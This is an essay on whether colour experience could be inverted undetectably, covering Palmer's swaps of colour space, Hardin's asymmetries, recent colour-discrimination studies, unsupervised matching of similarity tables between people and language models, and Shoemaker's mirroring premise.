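Some hues, which colour scientists call binary hues, look like mixtures. Orange looks reddish and yellowish, and purple looks reddish and bluish. One shade of red, however, looks neither yellowish nor bluish, and there are equally pure shades of yellow, green and blue. These four are the unique hues. They form two opponent pairs, red with green and blue with yellow, because nothing looks reddish green or bluish yellow. The Natural Color System, a standard way of ordering colours, spaces the unique hues a quarter of a circle apart and places every other hue according to how much of each it seems to contain.

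### Flips and turns that fail

Taken literally, spectrum inversion would reverse the order of colours in the rainbow. Stephen Palmer, in *Consciousness and Isomorphism*, treats this as a reflection of the hue circle across the diameter that passes through 550 nanometres, the midpoint of the visible spectrum. The reflection swaps red with purple, orange with blue, and yellow with cyan.

Similarity judgments would not reveal this swap. The inverted person would say, like everyone else, that red is more like orange than like green, but would experience purple as more like blue than like yellow-green. If colours formed a plain circle, any rotation, or any reflection across a diameter, would also leave similarity judgments unchanged. A computer matching two people's colours using only that circle would therefore have infinitely many equally good answers.

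Judgments about mixtures would reveal a swap that gives someone the experience of pure red from things everybody calls purple. That person would say that purple is a pure colour and red is a mixture. A 45-degree turn of the colour circle would be noticed for the same reason, because it moves unique red to orange. Only eight rearrangements of the circle, the same as the symmetries of a square, take unique hues (red, yellow, green and blue) to unique hues and keep similar hues together. Four are turns of 90, 180, 270 and 360 degrees, the last of which changes nothing. The other four are reflections across the red-green line, the blue-yellow line and the two diagonals between them.

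The 180-degree turn, which separates Invert from Nonvert, passes both tests on the circle but fails in the solid, because the most vivid yellows are much lighter than the most vivid blues. Unlike everyone else, the inverted person would say that the most vivid things called "blue" were lighter than the most vivid things called "yellow". Quarter turns also fail, because they make either red or green things look yellow, so the inverted person would find the most vivid of those lighter than the most vivid yellow things.

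### Palmer's three survivors

Palmer noticed that blue and yellow can swap unnoticed if black and white swap too. A lemon then looks blue, which is a dark colour when vivid. But white paper looks black, so the inverted person has learned to call dark-looking things "light" and still describes the lemon as lighter than a vivid blue flower. In Palmer's analysis, first published in 1999, three swaps pass the tests of similarity, mixture and lightness.

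| Swap | Red-green axis | Blue-yellow axis | Black-white axis | Tomato looks | Lemon looks | Coal looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-green swap | Reversed | Unchanged | Unchanged | Green | Yellow | Black |
| Blue-yellow swap | Unchanged | Reversed | Reversed | Red | Blue | White |
| Full swap | Reversed | Reversed | Reversed | Green | Blue | White |

Doing the same swap twice restores the original colours, and doing any two different swaps in succession produces the third. So if two of the swaps are symmetries of colour space, the third must be too. Evidence against one swap is therefore also evidence that at least one of the other two is not a symmetry, even if it doesn't show which.

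Palmer considers the red-green swap, which pseudonormal vision might produce, by far the most plausible. He argues that if people with pseudonormal vision exist, the swap is at least very hard to detect, because nobody has found such a person. But nobody would have found one if there were none, so the failure to find them is not itself evidence that the swap is hard to detect.

### What colour names add

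The three swaps are only approximate symmetries, and colour vocabulary gives one reason to doubt them. In 1969 Brent Berlin and Paul Kay compared colour words across languages, concentrating on basic colour terms, which are single, common words used mainly for colours. English has eleven: red, green, blue, yellow, black, white, grey, orange, purple, brown and pink. Russian arguably has another, *goluboi*, for light blue.

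Kay and Chad McDaniel later proposed that six of these categories are primary and that the others are overlaps between them. Orange is the overlap of red and yellow, and pink is the overlap of white and red. But many possible overlaps, such as blue-green and light green, have no basic term in any language. Palmer points out that if the basic terms reflect natural divisions in colour experience, none of his three swaps is a true symmetry. Applying each swap to Kay and McDaniel's definitions shows where it fails.

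| Category | Overlap of | Partner in the red-green swap | Partner in the blue-yellow swap | Partner in the full swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orange | Red and yellow | Yellow-green (no term) | Purple | Blue-green (no term) |
| Purple | Red and blue | Blue-green (no term) | Orange | Yellow-green (no term) |
| Brown | Black and yellow | Brown | Light blue (Russian term) | Light blue (Russian term) |
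| Pink | White and red | Light green (no term) | Dark red (no term) | Dark green (no term) |
| Grey | Black and white | Grey | Grey | Grey |

Pink makes all three swaps detectable. Apart from pink, the blue-yellow swap is surprisingly hard to detect, since orange and purple change places and Russian has a word for brown's counterpart. It is easier to detect in languages with fewer colour words, some of which have a single term for warm colours (reds, oranges and yellows) and another for cool colours (greens and blues). The blue-yellow swap would turn "red or yellow" into "red or blue", for which few languages, if any, have a basic term. The full swap exchanges warm and cool exactly, but leaves orange and purple without named counterparts.

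Palmer doubts that these mismatches would show in behaviour. Someone with the red-green swap should find it odd that there are words for orange and purple but not for yellow-green and blue-green. But that person has used the usual words since childhood, which might have made the usual divisions seem natural. Palmer therefore concludes that the behavioural evidence rules out all colour swaps if basic colour terms count, and all but three if they don't.

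### Hardin's asymmetries

The philosopher C. L. Hardin has argued that colour space is too irregular for an undetectable inversion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists several irregularities:

- People can distinguish more hues between red and blue than between green and yellow.
- Dark yellow is brown, which looks like a different colour, but dark blue is still blue.
- Pale bluish red is pink, which also looks like a different colour, but pale greenish yellow still looks much like vivid greenish yellow.
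- Red seems warm and blue seems cool.

An irregularity rules out a swap only if the swap exchanges the things being compared. Most of these comparisons are between colours that would change places in a simple 180-degree turn. The lightness of yellow already rules out that turn. The comparisons need adjusting before they can be used against Palmer's three swaps.

Only the full swap exchanges the red-to-blue quarter of the circle with the green-to-yellow quarter. The red-green swap exchanges the red-to-blue quarter with the green-to-blue quarter, and the blue-yellow swap exchanges it with the red-to-yellow quarter. So the difference in the number of hues, as stated, directly rules out only the full swap. At least one of the other two must then fail as well, but the comparison does not show which.

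The Munsell system aims to space colours evenly by appearance. Its hue circle has five equally spaced hues: red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Red to yellow, yellow to green and green to blue are each one interval, but blue to red is two, because purple lies between them. If this spacing is even roughly right, the quarter between blue and red is longer than the other three, and all three swaps would be noticeable because each puts a shorter quarter in its place. Someone with the red-green swap would see blue-greens when looking at purples, and couldn't distinguish some purples that other people can tell apart.

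This is the strongest of Hardin's asymmetries because it rests on which colours people can tell apart rather than what they call them. But it assumes that how finely people can tell colours apart depends on how the colours look. If the limit is set earlier, in the eye, it may not change when the experience does. Someone with switched pigments compares lights using the same two pigments as everybody else, so they might distinguish just as many purples even if the purples all looked blue-green to them.

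### New maps of colour discrimination

Until recently, researchers had measured colour discrimination at only a limited number of points. Hong, Bouhassira and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive characterization of human color discrimination thresholds*, mapped it across a whole plane of colours of equal luminance. Eight participants each completed about 6,000 trials, picking the odd one out of three objects. A statistical model estimated sensitivity across the rest of the plane, on the assumption that it varies smoothly. The model's predictions agreed well with another 6,000 trials per person held back as a check.

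Participants could detect the smallest colour differences near grey, and they needed larger differences as colours became more vivid. They shared this pattern, but their thresholds varied more from person to person for vivid colours than near grey. An inverted person would therefore stand out only if the swap changed the pattern by more than it ordinarily varies between people. Hong and colleagues describe the limit on discrimination as noise in the observer's internal representation, but they say that a distortion in how the visual system encodes the stimulus could produce the same thresholds.

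Colour space looks more lopsided when it is measured with larger colour differences. In *An empirical three-dimensional metric field for color space*, Koenderink, van Doorn and colleagues (2026) asked eight observers to adjust a disc until its colour looked qualitatively different from that of the ring around it. This takes about ten times the smallest difference people can detect. The observers did this for 35 colours from across the range of an ordinary display, moving away from each in 14 directions. Some observers required a much bigger difference than others, but once the researchers adjusted for this, the observers' maps were much alike.

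The regions of colours that looked qualitatively the same grew steadily from black to white, and grew faster towards cyan, blue and green than towards red, yellow and purple. At first sight, the growth from black to white rules out both swaps that exchange black and white, and the difference between cool and warm colours is another reason to reject the full swap.

However, Koenderink and colleagues measured these regions in the units of the display's signal. Stretching the scale near black and compressing it near white could make the regions along the grey axis equal in size without changing how anything looked. The number of steps along a path from one colour to another does not depend on the units, so a decisive test would look for any rearrangement of the whole map that preserved all the step counts. The lopsided regions alone do not show whether one exists, but the new data could support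 such a test, since the map can be converted into other coordinate systems.

An undetectable swap would have to preserve both people's ability to detect small differences in hue and their judgments of the size of larger ones, because either could expose it. *Increasing magnitude of color differences amplifies category effects* (2024) compared the two and found that they followed roughly opposite trends over about half of the hue circle.

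### Brown, pink and warmth

Brown is dark yellow, and the red-green swap leaves both black and yellow unchanged, so brown poses no problem for that swap. The other two swaps exchange black with white and yellow with blue, so they pair brown with light blue rather than with the dark blue that Hardin compares it with. English speakers usually regard light blue as a kind of blue but do not regard brown as a kind of yellow. This is still an asymmetry, but Russian has a separate word for light blue, which suggests that part of the asymmetry could come from vocabulary. Pink has no named partner under any of the swaps, but this evidence is also about how people describe and classify colours, and it is weaker than evidence that they fail to tell two colours apart.

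*Hering's opponent-colors theory fails a key test in a non-Western culture* (Conway, Malik-Moraleda and Gibson, 2022) cites earlier studies which found that infants already have a category for purple, so language cannot be the source of every colour category. If infants have no matching category for blue-green, colour words could not explain the difference, and it would be evidence against the red-green swap.

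Warmth is harder to classify. Hardin suspects that the reddish colour of fire doesn't fully explain why people call red warm. The imbalance that Koenderink and colleagues found roughly follows the division between warm and cool, since people distinguish cool colours less finely. They suggest that vision may have adapted to natural light and surfaces, which vary mainly in intensity and in the balance between long and short wavelengths. They leave open whether the asymmetry comes from this adaptation, a specific neural mechanism or both. Even if people learned the word "warm" from fire, the difference in discrimination could remain.

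### Are the unique hues real?

Palmer's analysis relied on unique hues to rule out the reversed rainbow and the 45-degree turn. The idea that these hues are basic to colour vision comes mainly from the physiologist Ewald Hering, who argued that the visual system has one built-in mechanism for red and green and another for blue and yellow. The classic evidence comes from experiments in which, for example, people add green light to an orange light until it looks neither reddish nor greenish. English speakers find this easy, and they largely agree on the yellow that results.

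Conway and colleagues tried a version of the task with the Tsimane', a people of the Bolivian Amazon who have no consistent word for yellow and do not learn at school that certain colours are primary. The researchers showed participants coloured chips running from red through yellow to green, and asked them to pick the one that was least red and least green. The 21 English speakers mostly chose from a few yellow chips. The 58 Tsimane' speakers chose from a much wider range. The 31 who also spoke Spanish, and so had a word for yellow, made much the same choices as those who spoke only Tsimane', so having the word does not explain the English speakers' agreement.

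The researchers made sure that the participants understood the words for red and green. Both groups most often chose the same chips as the best red and the best green. But only 42 per cent of Tsimane' speakers chose that green chip, compared with 90 per cent of English speakers. Their answers therefore varied more even for a colour they had a word for, which may explain some of the spread in the main task. The experiment is better evidence that agreement on pure yellow is not universal than that pure yellow does not exist.

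Other behavioural evidence counts against the special status of unique hues. Conway and colleagues cite findings that people vary considerably in which blue and green they consider pure, and that they are no more consistent in choosing unique hues than intermediate ones.

The evidence from brain studies is less clear. Forder, Bosten and colleagues (2017), in *A neural signature of the unique hues*, found that one electrical response, about 230 milliseconds after a colour appeared, peaked earlier for unique hues than for intermediate ones. But they placed the response after the perceptual stage of processing, and it might reflect how readily people name the colours.

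Ambati, Narhi-Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering the neural representations of color appearance*, scanned ten people while they rated how much red, yellow, green or blue they saw in various hues. In and around the colour-sensitive visual area hV4, activity reflected how similar the hues were, whichever colour the participants were rating. Patterns like Hering's opponent colours appeared in parts of the frontal and parietal cortex, and they changed with the colour being rated. These parts do not respond selectively to colour when people are only looking at it. This suggests that the opponent pattern may come partly from the act of judging colours in those terms, although people could still be judging a real feature of their experience.

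If people learn which hues are pure, a child with a reversed rainbow or a 45-degree turn could presumably learn to give the usual answers, and the test of mixtures would no longer expose either swap. But in Palmer's solid the lightness of yellow still would, because both swaps put the lightest of the vivid colours at the wrong hue. The reversed rainbow, for example, exchanges yellow with cyan. Only the three rearrangements that Palmer identified keep the light yellow bulge and the dark blue bulge in their proper relation, so any other swap could still be detected.

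### The geometry of large differences

Early theorists of colour space, including Erwin Schrödinger, took it to be Riemannian. In a Riemannian space, distance is the length of the shortest path, and the small steps along that path add up to the whole. If d(A, C) is the felt difference between colours A and C, and B lies on the shortest path between them, then

d(A, C) = d(A, B) + d(B, C).

Recent experiments suggest that the felt difference between two colours is smaller than the sum of the felt differences between the steps from one to the other, an effect known as diminishing returns. If, for illustration, the felt difference were the square root of the length of the path, two steps of length 1 would each feel like a difference of 1, which adds up to 2, but the difference between the ends would be only √2, or about 1.4.

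Roxana Bujack and colleagues reported the effect for greys in 2022. According to *Maximum likelihood estimation of difference scaling functions for suprathreshold judgments*, the experiment used 320 sets of three shades and collected 250 to 300 responses to each. Stark, Turton and Bujack, in *Diminishing Returns in Perceptual Color Space* (2025), looked for the same effect along a line from green to pink and another from blue to orange. They showed 755 online participants three colours in a row and asked which of the outer two differed more from the middle one. Accuracy fell as the differences grew, and models that allowed for diminishing returns predicted the answers better than models that did not. A model fitted to one line did worse on the other, so the effect is not equally strong everywhere.

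Diminishing returns alone would not break a symmetry. If the same rule converted path length into felt difference everywhere, any swap that preserved all the path lengths would also preserve the felt differences. Because the rule varies, a swap must also match places where large differences shrink to the same extent. Stark and colleagues tested two lines at right angles. Their result counts against a quarter turn, which would exchange the lines, but none of Palmer's three swaps does that. The full swap reverses each line and moves it to a different lightness, and they tested only one lightness. Blue-to-orange judgments looked lopsided, but the researchers attribute this to uneven spacing of the test colours, caused by the limits of computer screens.

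Bujack's team has also worked on Helmholtz and Schrödinger's idea that perceived differences between colours are enough to define hue, saturation and lightness. *The Geometry of Color in the Light of a Non-Riemannian Space* (2025) updates Schrödinger's definitions to allow for diminishing returns, and replaces his straight lines from each colour to black with the shortest paths in perceptual space. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Research formalizes definitions essential to understanding color perception* (2026) presents the work as proof that colour attributes "are not just in the eye of the beholder". If the definitions succeed, a complete record of perceived differences would contain the hue, saturation and lightness information needed to search for symmetries, but two people whose colours differed by an exact symmetry would produce identical records.

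## How well can colours be matched between people by similarity alone?

If colour space had an exact symmetry, nobody could match one person's colours to another's by similarity alone, because a swapped matching would fit as well as the right one. Researchers have recently tried to match colours this way by taking a table of dissimilarities from each of two groups of people, hiding the names of the colours, and having a computer work out which colours correspond. This is structural translation applied to colour, using similarity judgments where de Blanc used transitions and sensor symbols.

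### Matching two tables without labels

The usual way to compare two such tables is to correlate them, lining up red with red and blue with blue. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Is my "red" your "red"?*, object that this takes for granted the correspondence in question. They use a method called Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, which allows any colour in one table to correspond to any colour in the other. Let Dᵢⱼ be the dissimilarity between colours i and j in the first table, and D′ₖₗ the dissimilarity between colours k and l in the second. The method looks for the matching Γ that minimises

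Σᵢⱼₖₗ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ.

Γᵢₖ is the weight with which colour i in one table corresponds to colour k in the other. With n colours in each table, every colour has a total weight of 1/n, divided among its possible matches. If i is matched to k and j to l, the formula adds a penalty whenever the distance between i and j in the first table differs from the distance between k and l in the second. It never compares a colour in one table directly with a colour in the other.

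For example, suppose that one person rates red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 5 apart, and orange and blue 6 apart. A second person's table lists three unnamed colours, with x and y 6 apart, x and z 5 apart, and y and z 2 apart. Only y and z are close together, so they must be red and orange, which leaves x for blue. Blue is nearer to red than to orange, so z is red and y is orange. This matching scores zero, and exchanging red and orange scores 0.44. The margin shrinks as red and orange become more alike in their distance from blue:

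| Distance from orange to blue, in both tables | Score of the right matching | Score with red and orange exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.44 |
| 5.1 | 0 | 0.0044 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, swapping red and orange leaves the similarity ratings unchanged, so no search can determine which matching is right. In the middle row, the right matching still fits best, but a small random error in the ratings could make a wrong one fit better.

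Blends of two perfect matchings are also perfect under de Blanc's measure, but not under this one. If red and orange in the last row each go half to y and half to z, the score rises to 0.89, because splitting red between two colours that are 2 apart treats red as if it were some distance from itself. When there is an exact symmetry, a program will therefore tend to settle on one of the exact matchings instead of a blend.

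With 93 colours there are about 10¹⁴⁴ one-to-one matchings, far too many to try them all. Kawakita and colleagues instead ran 200 searches from random starting points for each comparison. To help the search, they added a term that favours matchings that spread their weight, and they varied its strength from run to run. They then kept the run with the lowest score on the original formula, without the added term. They used the colour names only at the end, to count how many colours that run had matched correctly.

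### Ninety-three colours

In the online experiment, 426 people with ordinary colour vision saw pairs of coloured discs, each pair for a quarter of a second, and rated the difference between the two colours from 0 to 7. The 93 colours make 4,371 pairs, including each colour paired with itself, and nobody rated more than 162, so the researchers pooled the ratings of 128 people. They placed the colours as points in a space that fitted those ratings and measured the distances between the points. They then matched this table of distances with one from 128 other people, and repeated the process for 20 random pairs of groups. They did the same with 257 people who said they were colour-blind and whose answers on a standard test supported this. Most of these people probably had some form of red-green blindness.

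| Groups compared | Right colour ranked first | Right colour in the top three | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups with ordinary vision | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Two colour-blind groups | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| One group of each kind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Chance | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

Between groups with ordinary vision, the computer ranked the right colour first only about half the time, but its errors were usually small. When the researchers overlaid one group's colours on the other's, similar colours were close together. Palmer's red-green swap would have matched most reds to greens, so the search can rarely, if ever, have settled on anything like it. The measured similarities are asymmetrical enough to determine a matching, at least roughly. The success rate does not show how much better the right matching fit than the alternatives.

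The result also doesn't show that colour space has no symmetry, because the choice of colours could be the reason only one matching fits. Three points on a circle, at 0, 30 and 120 degrees, are 30, 90 and 120 degrees apart. All three distances differ, so only one matching fits, even though the circle has infinitely many symmetries. The 93 colours came from a standard colour system and might be unevenly spread in a similar way. To test one of Palmer's swaps, the sample would have to include the colour that the swap substitutes for each colour in it.

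In *Principal bundle geometry of qualia*, Oizumi, Lim and Kanai (2026) model hue as a position on a circle that the brain generates by responding in a regular way to rotations of hue. They treat this as an idealisation and say that real perceptual spaces are markedly asymmetrical. On their model, any two people whose brains work like this have hue circles of the same basic shape, but the shared shape alone would not show which hue in one circle corresponds to which in the other. They propose comparing whole structures, including saturation and lightness, before concluding that two people's structures are equivalent.

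Pooling also hides differences between individuals. To average the ratings within a group, the researchers had to assume that colours with the same name correspond across its members, an assumption they avoided between groups. If one person in a hundred had colours arranged unusually, the average would barely change. Kawakita and colleagues estimate that matching two individuals would take more than 4,000 ratings from each, nearly the number of possible pairs, and they plan to collect them. In *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, Zimnicki and Rogers took a step in this direction by fitting a separate three-dimensional space to each participant's judgments of 58 colours. A participant's own space helped predict judgments left out of the fitting, which suggests that some of the variation between people is not noise.

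### Why colour-blind observers did not match

The computer failed to match colours between colour-blind people and everyone else, even though the groups' similarity tables were fairly alike. In the example that Kawakita and colleagues describe in detail, the tables had a correlation of 0.66, but the computer matched only one colour in 93 correctly. They suggest that local differences caused the failure, since reds and greens lie close together for colour-blind people and far apart for everyone else.

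Colour-blind groups matched each other slightly better than groups with ordinary vision did, so their similarity table must be irregular enough to fix a matching. Too much symmetry therefore can't explain the mismatch between the two kinds of participant. Their tables are irregular in different ways. They also used different response scales, 0 to 7 and −4 to 4 without a zero, which may have added to the mismatch but would not explain why reds and greens in particular moved together.

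Kawakita and colleagues conjecture that people whose structures don't match must have different experiences. This is hard to doubt for red-green blindness, because people who have it can't tell apart some colours that others can. The conjecture is less secure as a general rule. The researchers warn that similarity ratings may reflect people's concepts as well as their experiences, so two people who see the same colours might still rate them differently.

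### Language models

An earlier paper by the same team, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures* (Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), reports a test of the method on two language models, comparing their ratings with people's. This is an early result, since the better model was the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The models received the colours only as the six-character codes that web designers use, and rated pairs of codes on the scale that people had used. For comparison, the researchers computed distances in the colour spaces RGB, which records the red, green and blue components of a colour on a screen, and LAB, whose distances are meant to approximate visible differences.

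| Compared with people who have ordinary vision | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| RGB | 0.60 | 5.4% |

LAB has nearly as high a correlation as GPT-4 but almost no correct matches. Two tables can correlate highly because both show reds as different from blues, even if they differ in the finer detail needed to match each red correctly.

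GPT-4's higher score is not comparable with the 51 per cent that groups of people achieved with each other, because Kawakita and colleagues tested the models against the average ratings of all 426 participants, which contain less noise than the ratings of 128. A version of GPT-4 that took coloured patches as input did slightly worse than the one that read colour codes. The structure in the models' ratings most likely comes from the large amount of text in which people describe and compare colours. The models and the participants also shared a language, English, which the researchers think may have helped.

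Words do not capture everything people see. Liao, Sawayama and Xiao (2024), in *Probing the link between vision and language in material perception*, asked 16 people to arrange 72 pictures of soaps, rocks, squishy toys and blends of these by how similar the materials looked, then describe each picture in words. The arrangements gave one table of similarities, and a language model converted the descriptions into another. The average tables correlated at 0.74, about as well as GPT-4's colour similarities did with people's. But Gromov-Wasserstein matching showed that the two tables did not align well picture by picture, especially for the blends. Describing pictures freely is a different task from giving numerical ratings, which may explain some of the contrast with colour. Still, GPT-4's success may partly reflect how thoroughly people have put colour into words and codes.

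### Children and adults

Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study in which Moriguchi's team compared how Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8 and Japanese adults judge the similarity of colours. Participants rated pairs drawn from nine colours on a four-point scale. About half of the three-year-olds finished the task and gave reliable answers. The overall similarity structure was much the same at every age and in both countries, though judgments of a few pairs moved towards the adult pattern as the children got older. Children's use of colour names changes a great deal over these years, so if language shaped the similarity structure, young children might be expected to have a different one.

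Bosten and Franklin (2025), in *Do color similarity judgments vary with age*, dispute that these judgments drift with age. They simulated each child by taking a random adult's ratings and adding errors, including random answers on 20 per cent of pairs for three-year-olds, falling to 5 per cent for twelve-year-olds. The simulated children showed the same changes with age. When adults rate a pair near the bottom of a four-point scale, errors mostly raise the average because there is little room for lower ratings. This explanation does not undermine the main finding, and if anything it makes children and adults look more alike.

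Bosten and Franklin's deeper criticism is that models of basic colour signals early in the visual system can largely account for similarity ratings. Agreement between people may therefore reflect how their eyes work, and the task cannot isolate anything specific to experience.

The switched pigments of pseudonormal vision illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that the rated difference between two colours depends on the size of the difference between their signals in the red-green channel, sᵢ and sⱼ. Switching the pigments reverses the sign of both signals, but

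|(−sᵢ) − (−sⱼ)| = |sᵢ − sⱼ|.

For this channel, the person's table would be the same as everyone else's. A computer would therefore match this person's tomato with other people's tomatoes, whether the tomato looked red or green to this person.

### Does the same structure mean the same experience?

The computer's success shows that the tables pick out the same stimuli. The names used to grade its answers refer to coloured discs on a screen, so a correct answer means that a disc has the same place in both groups' similarity ratings. The disc may still look different to the two groups. A printed copy of one group's table would match the original perfectly, even though paper does not see colours.

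Some press coverage has gone further, presenting similar structures as strong evidence that people share the same colour experiences. The philosopher Keith Allen criticises this inference in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He points out that language models also produce matching structures, and that this does not make them conscious of colour. Kawakita and colleagues agree about the models. They describe a match as necessary but not sufficient for two people to have the same experiences.

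A functionalist can accept all this and ask for more relations. Similarity ratings capture only a small part of what a colour does in someone's mind, and a sheet of paper has none of the rest. Kawakita and colleagues also want to add relations, such as comparisons between colours and musical tones, because they think each one narrows down the experience further. Adding relations would help with non-uniqueness, but not with omission if the same relations could hold among different experiences.

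*Towards a Mathematical Structure of Global Phenomenal Consciousness* describes theories on which the redness of red simply is its position among other colour experiences, such as being more like orange than like blue. On these theories, a full description of that position leaves nothing out by definition. Supporters sometimes appeal to the Yoneda lemma, a theorem in category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies objects through the structure-preserving maps between them. The lemma implies that all of an object's relations to all the objects in its category determine it up to isomorphism. A table of 93 colours contains far less than that. "Up to isomorphism" also means that the lemma doesn't distinguish between objects with the same structure, so it can't show that experiences with the same structure are the same.

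In *Can extrinsic methods reveal intrinsic structure?*, Hendren, Grasso and colleagues (2026) draw on integrated information theory, which holds that every experience is identical to a structure of causes and effects within the system that has it. They call similarity ratings an extrinsic method because the ratings relate one experience to others, and they agree that a match between people is necessary but not sufficient for their experiences to be the same. In their view, red has an internal structure of its own, which explains why it resembles orange. They add that a purely relational account faces Newman's objection that its descriptions are too easy to satisfy.

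Introspection can't reveal this internal structure, since red just seems red, with no parts to pick out. Hendren and colleagues therefore propose using the ratings as a guide. Researchers would first identify the groups of neurons that support colour experience and calculate the causal structure of each. They would then look for a way to compare these structures that reproduces the similarities people report. Whatever feature of the structures produced this match would be a candidate for what makes a colour look as it does.

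Nobody can yet carry this out. It is uncertain which neurons are relevant, the calculation is very demanding, and Hendren and colleagues call their notion of a colour's causal structure a placeholder. Even if the calculation could be done, its result would be checked against the same similarity ratings, which could not distinguish between two accounts of redness that predicted the same similarities. To choose between them, Hendren and colleagues would have to rely on the theory's claim that experience is causal structure, which they hope to support by explaining how space, time and objects appear to us. The ratings alone cannot establish that claim, but if it is right, they can help to locate redness in the brain.

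## If colour space has no symmetry, is inversion ruled out?

If Hardin is right about the asymmetries, and no rearrangement of human colours preserves every relation between them, then there is only one way to match one person's colours to another's by structure. Shoemaker (2002), in *Content, Character and Color I*, draws a similar conclusion about matching experiences to the colours of things. He distinguishes a creature's colour experience space, which orders its experiences by similarity, from its colour property space, which orders the colours it sees in things. If the two share an asymmetrical structure, only one pairing of experiences with colours preserves the similarities, at least under fixed viewing conditions.

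If a creature's colour space has no symmetry, there is at most one way to match its colour experiences to another creature's while preserving their structure. The matched experiences might still feel different, because two states could have the same place in the structure but differ in quality. The translation would then fail because it leaves out that difference.

Asymmetry also counts only against undetectable swaps, and Shoemaker describes a detectable one that needs no symmetry. In his example, two species have colour experiences that form the same asymmetrical structure, but their eyes group surfaces differently. Surface A has the place in the first species' structure that surface B has in the second's, and vice versa. If experiences in the same place feel alike, A looks to the first species the way B looks to the second. Shoemaker sees no reason to think either species is misperceiving.

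The two species disagree about which surfaces resemble which, so they aren't functional duplicates and a functionalist has nothing to explain. But the case shows that matching experiences by similarity can conflict with matching them by stimulus. A computer that compared only the two species' similarity tables would pair the first species' experience of A with the second's experience of B. If researchers graded its answers by the names of the surfaces, as Kawakita and colleagues did with coloured discs, they would mark this pairing as an error, even though the two experiences feel the same.

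### The mirroring premise

The argument from asymmetry rules out inversion between functional duplicates only if the felt similarities among a creature's experiences match the similarities among the functional states in which it has them. This is the mirroring premise. It implies that if tomatoes cause a state functionally closer to the one oranges cause than to the one the sky causes, then seeing a tomato must also feel more like seeing an orange than like seeing the sky.

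Let q assign to each of a person's functional colour states the experience that the person has in it, and let q′ do the same for a functional duplicate. Write d for felt difference and D for functional difference. The mirroring premise gives, for any two functional states a and b,

d(q(a), q(b)) = D(a, b) = d(q′(a), q′(b)).

We also assume that the two people have the same set of possible colour experiences. Undoing q and then applying q′ maps that set onto itself and preserves every felt difference, so the combination is an automorphism of colour experience. If the only automorphism is the one that maps each experience to itself, then q and q′ are the same, and the duplicates have the same experience in every state.

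For the three colours in the matching example, both duplicates judge red and orange to differ by 2, red and blue by 5, and orange and blue by 6, because these judgments are part of their functional organisation.

| What the duplicate experiences on seeing red, orange and blue things | Felt differences, in the same order | What excludes the case |
|---|---|---|
| Red, orange, blue | 2, 5, 6 | Nothing |
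| Orange, red, blue | 2, 6, 5 | Mirroring |
| Blue, orange, red | 6, 5, 2 | Mirroring |
| Three colours unknown to us, with the same differences | 2, 5, 6 | The same stock of experiences |

Shoemaker's account of similarity supports the premise. He argues that a physical state counts as a colour experience only if it plays the role of one in linking the senses to behaviour. States that feel different must enable the creature to tell their causes apart in suitable circumstances, and states that feel alike must enable it to recognise a colour it has seen before. Similarities among experiences must also affect beliefs, including beliefs about the experiences themselves. A scientist studying the colours bees see would therefore start with what bees can distinguish and recognise.

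If we deny the premise, we have to accept that the duplicate can be attentive and sincere but still wrong about how its own experiences compare. In the second row of the table, the duplicate insists that the thing that looks red to us is more like the blue thing than the orange thing is, but in its own experience the orange thing is more like the blue one. Chalmers's dancing qualia argument relies on the implausibility of mistakes like this. Those who doubt that healthy people always know what they are experiencing will find such mistakes easier to accept.

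A defender of inversion can reply that Shoemaker has described the functional states and not the feelings. Perhaps those states must affect discrimination, recognition and belief as he says, but someone who thinks feeling can vary independently of function will want to know why felt similarity can't do so too. The answer depends on what "felt similarity" means. If it means the similarity a person is disposed to report, mirroring is true by definition but doesn't limit how the experiences themselves feel. If it means a resemblance between the qualities, the premise does limit how they feel, but it needs a defence. Shoemaker's defence, which seems reasonable but isn't a proof, is that an inner resemblance with no bearing on what anyone notices or believes would be a strange kind of resemblance.

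Even so, the premise is weaker than functionalism, because it makes only the relations among experiences depend on function and leaves the individual qualities open. Shoemaker, who criticises functionalism about individual qualities, accepts something close to this premise. The argument from asymmetry is therefore most effective against people who share his position. It is less effective against those who reject mirroring, and if mirroring is only a law of nature, inversion remains logically possible.

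### Creatures with symmetrical colours

Functionalism is a theory about every possible creature, so one possible creature with an undetectable inversion would refute it, whatever human colours are like. Shoemaker suggested someone who sees only black, white and grey. We know roughly what that would be like from photographs and old films. If lightness runs from 0 for black to 100 for white, the swap replaces each lightness L with 100 − L. Differences stay the same, because

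|(100 − L₁) − (100 − L₂)| = |L₁ − L₂|.

The inverted person sees a photograph as we would see its negative, and has learned to call the dark-looking parts "light".

This might not work for human vision. According to Ross, Justin Broackes argues that any exchange of black and white would be detectable. He adds that vivid red and vivid green differ so much in lightness that even a red-green swap could be hidden only by exchanging black and white too, and concludes that every human inversion would probably be detected. Shoemaker could accept all this and instead imagine a creature whose greys are evenly arranged.

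Block suggests that our genes may make us unwilling to give light green its own name, although we readily call light red "pink". People with similar visual experience could find both names equally natural, and genetic engineers might even be able to produce such people. This would remove one of the weaker asymmetries. To make colour space symmetrical, the engineers would also have to even out the number of hues that people can distinguish in each quarter of the colour circle, and it would then be less certain that these people's experiences were still like ours.

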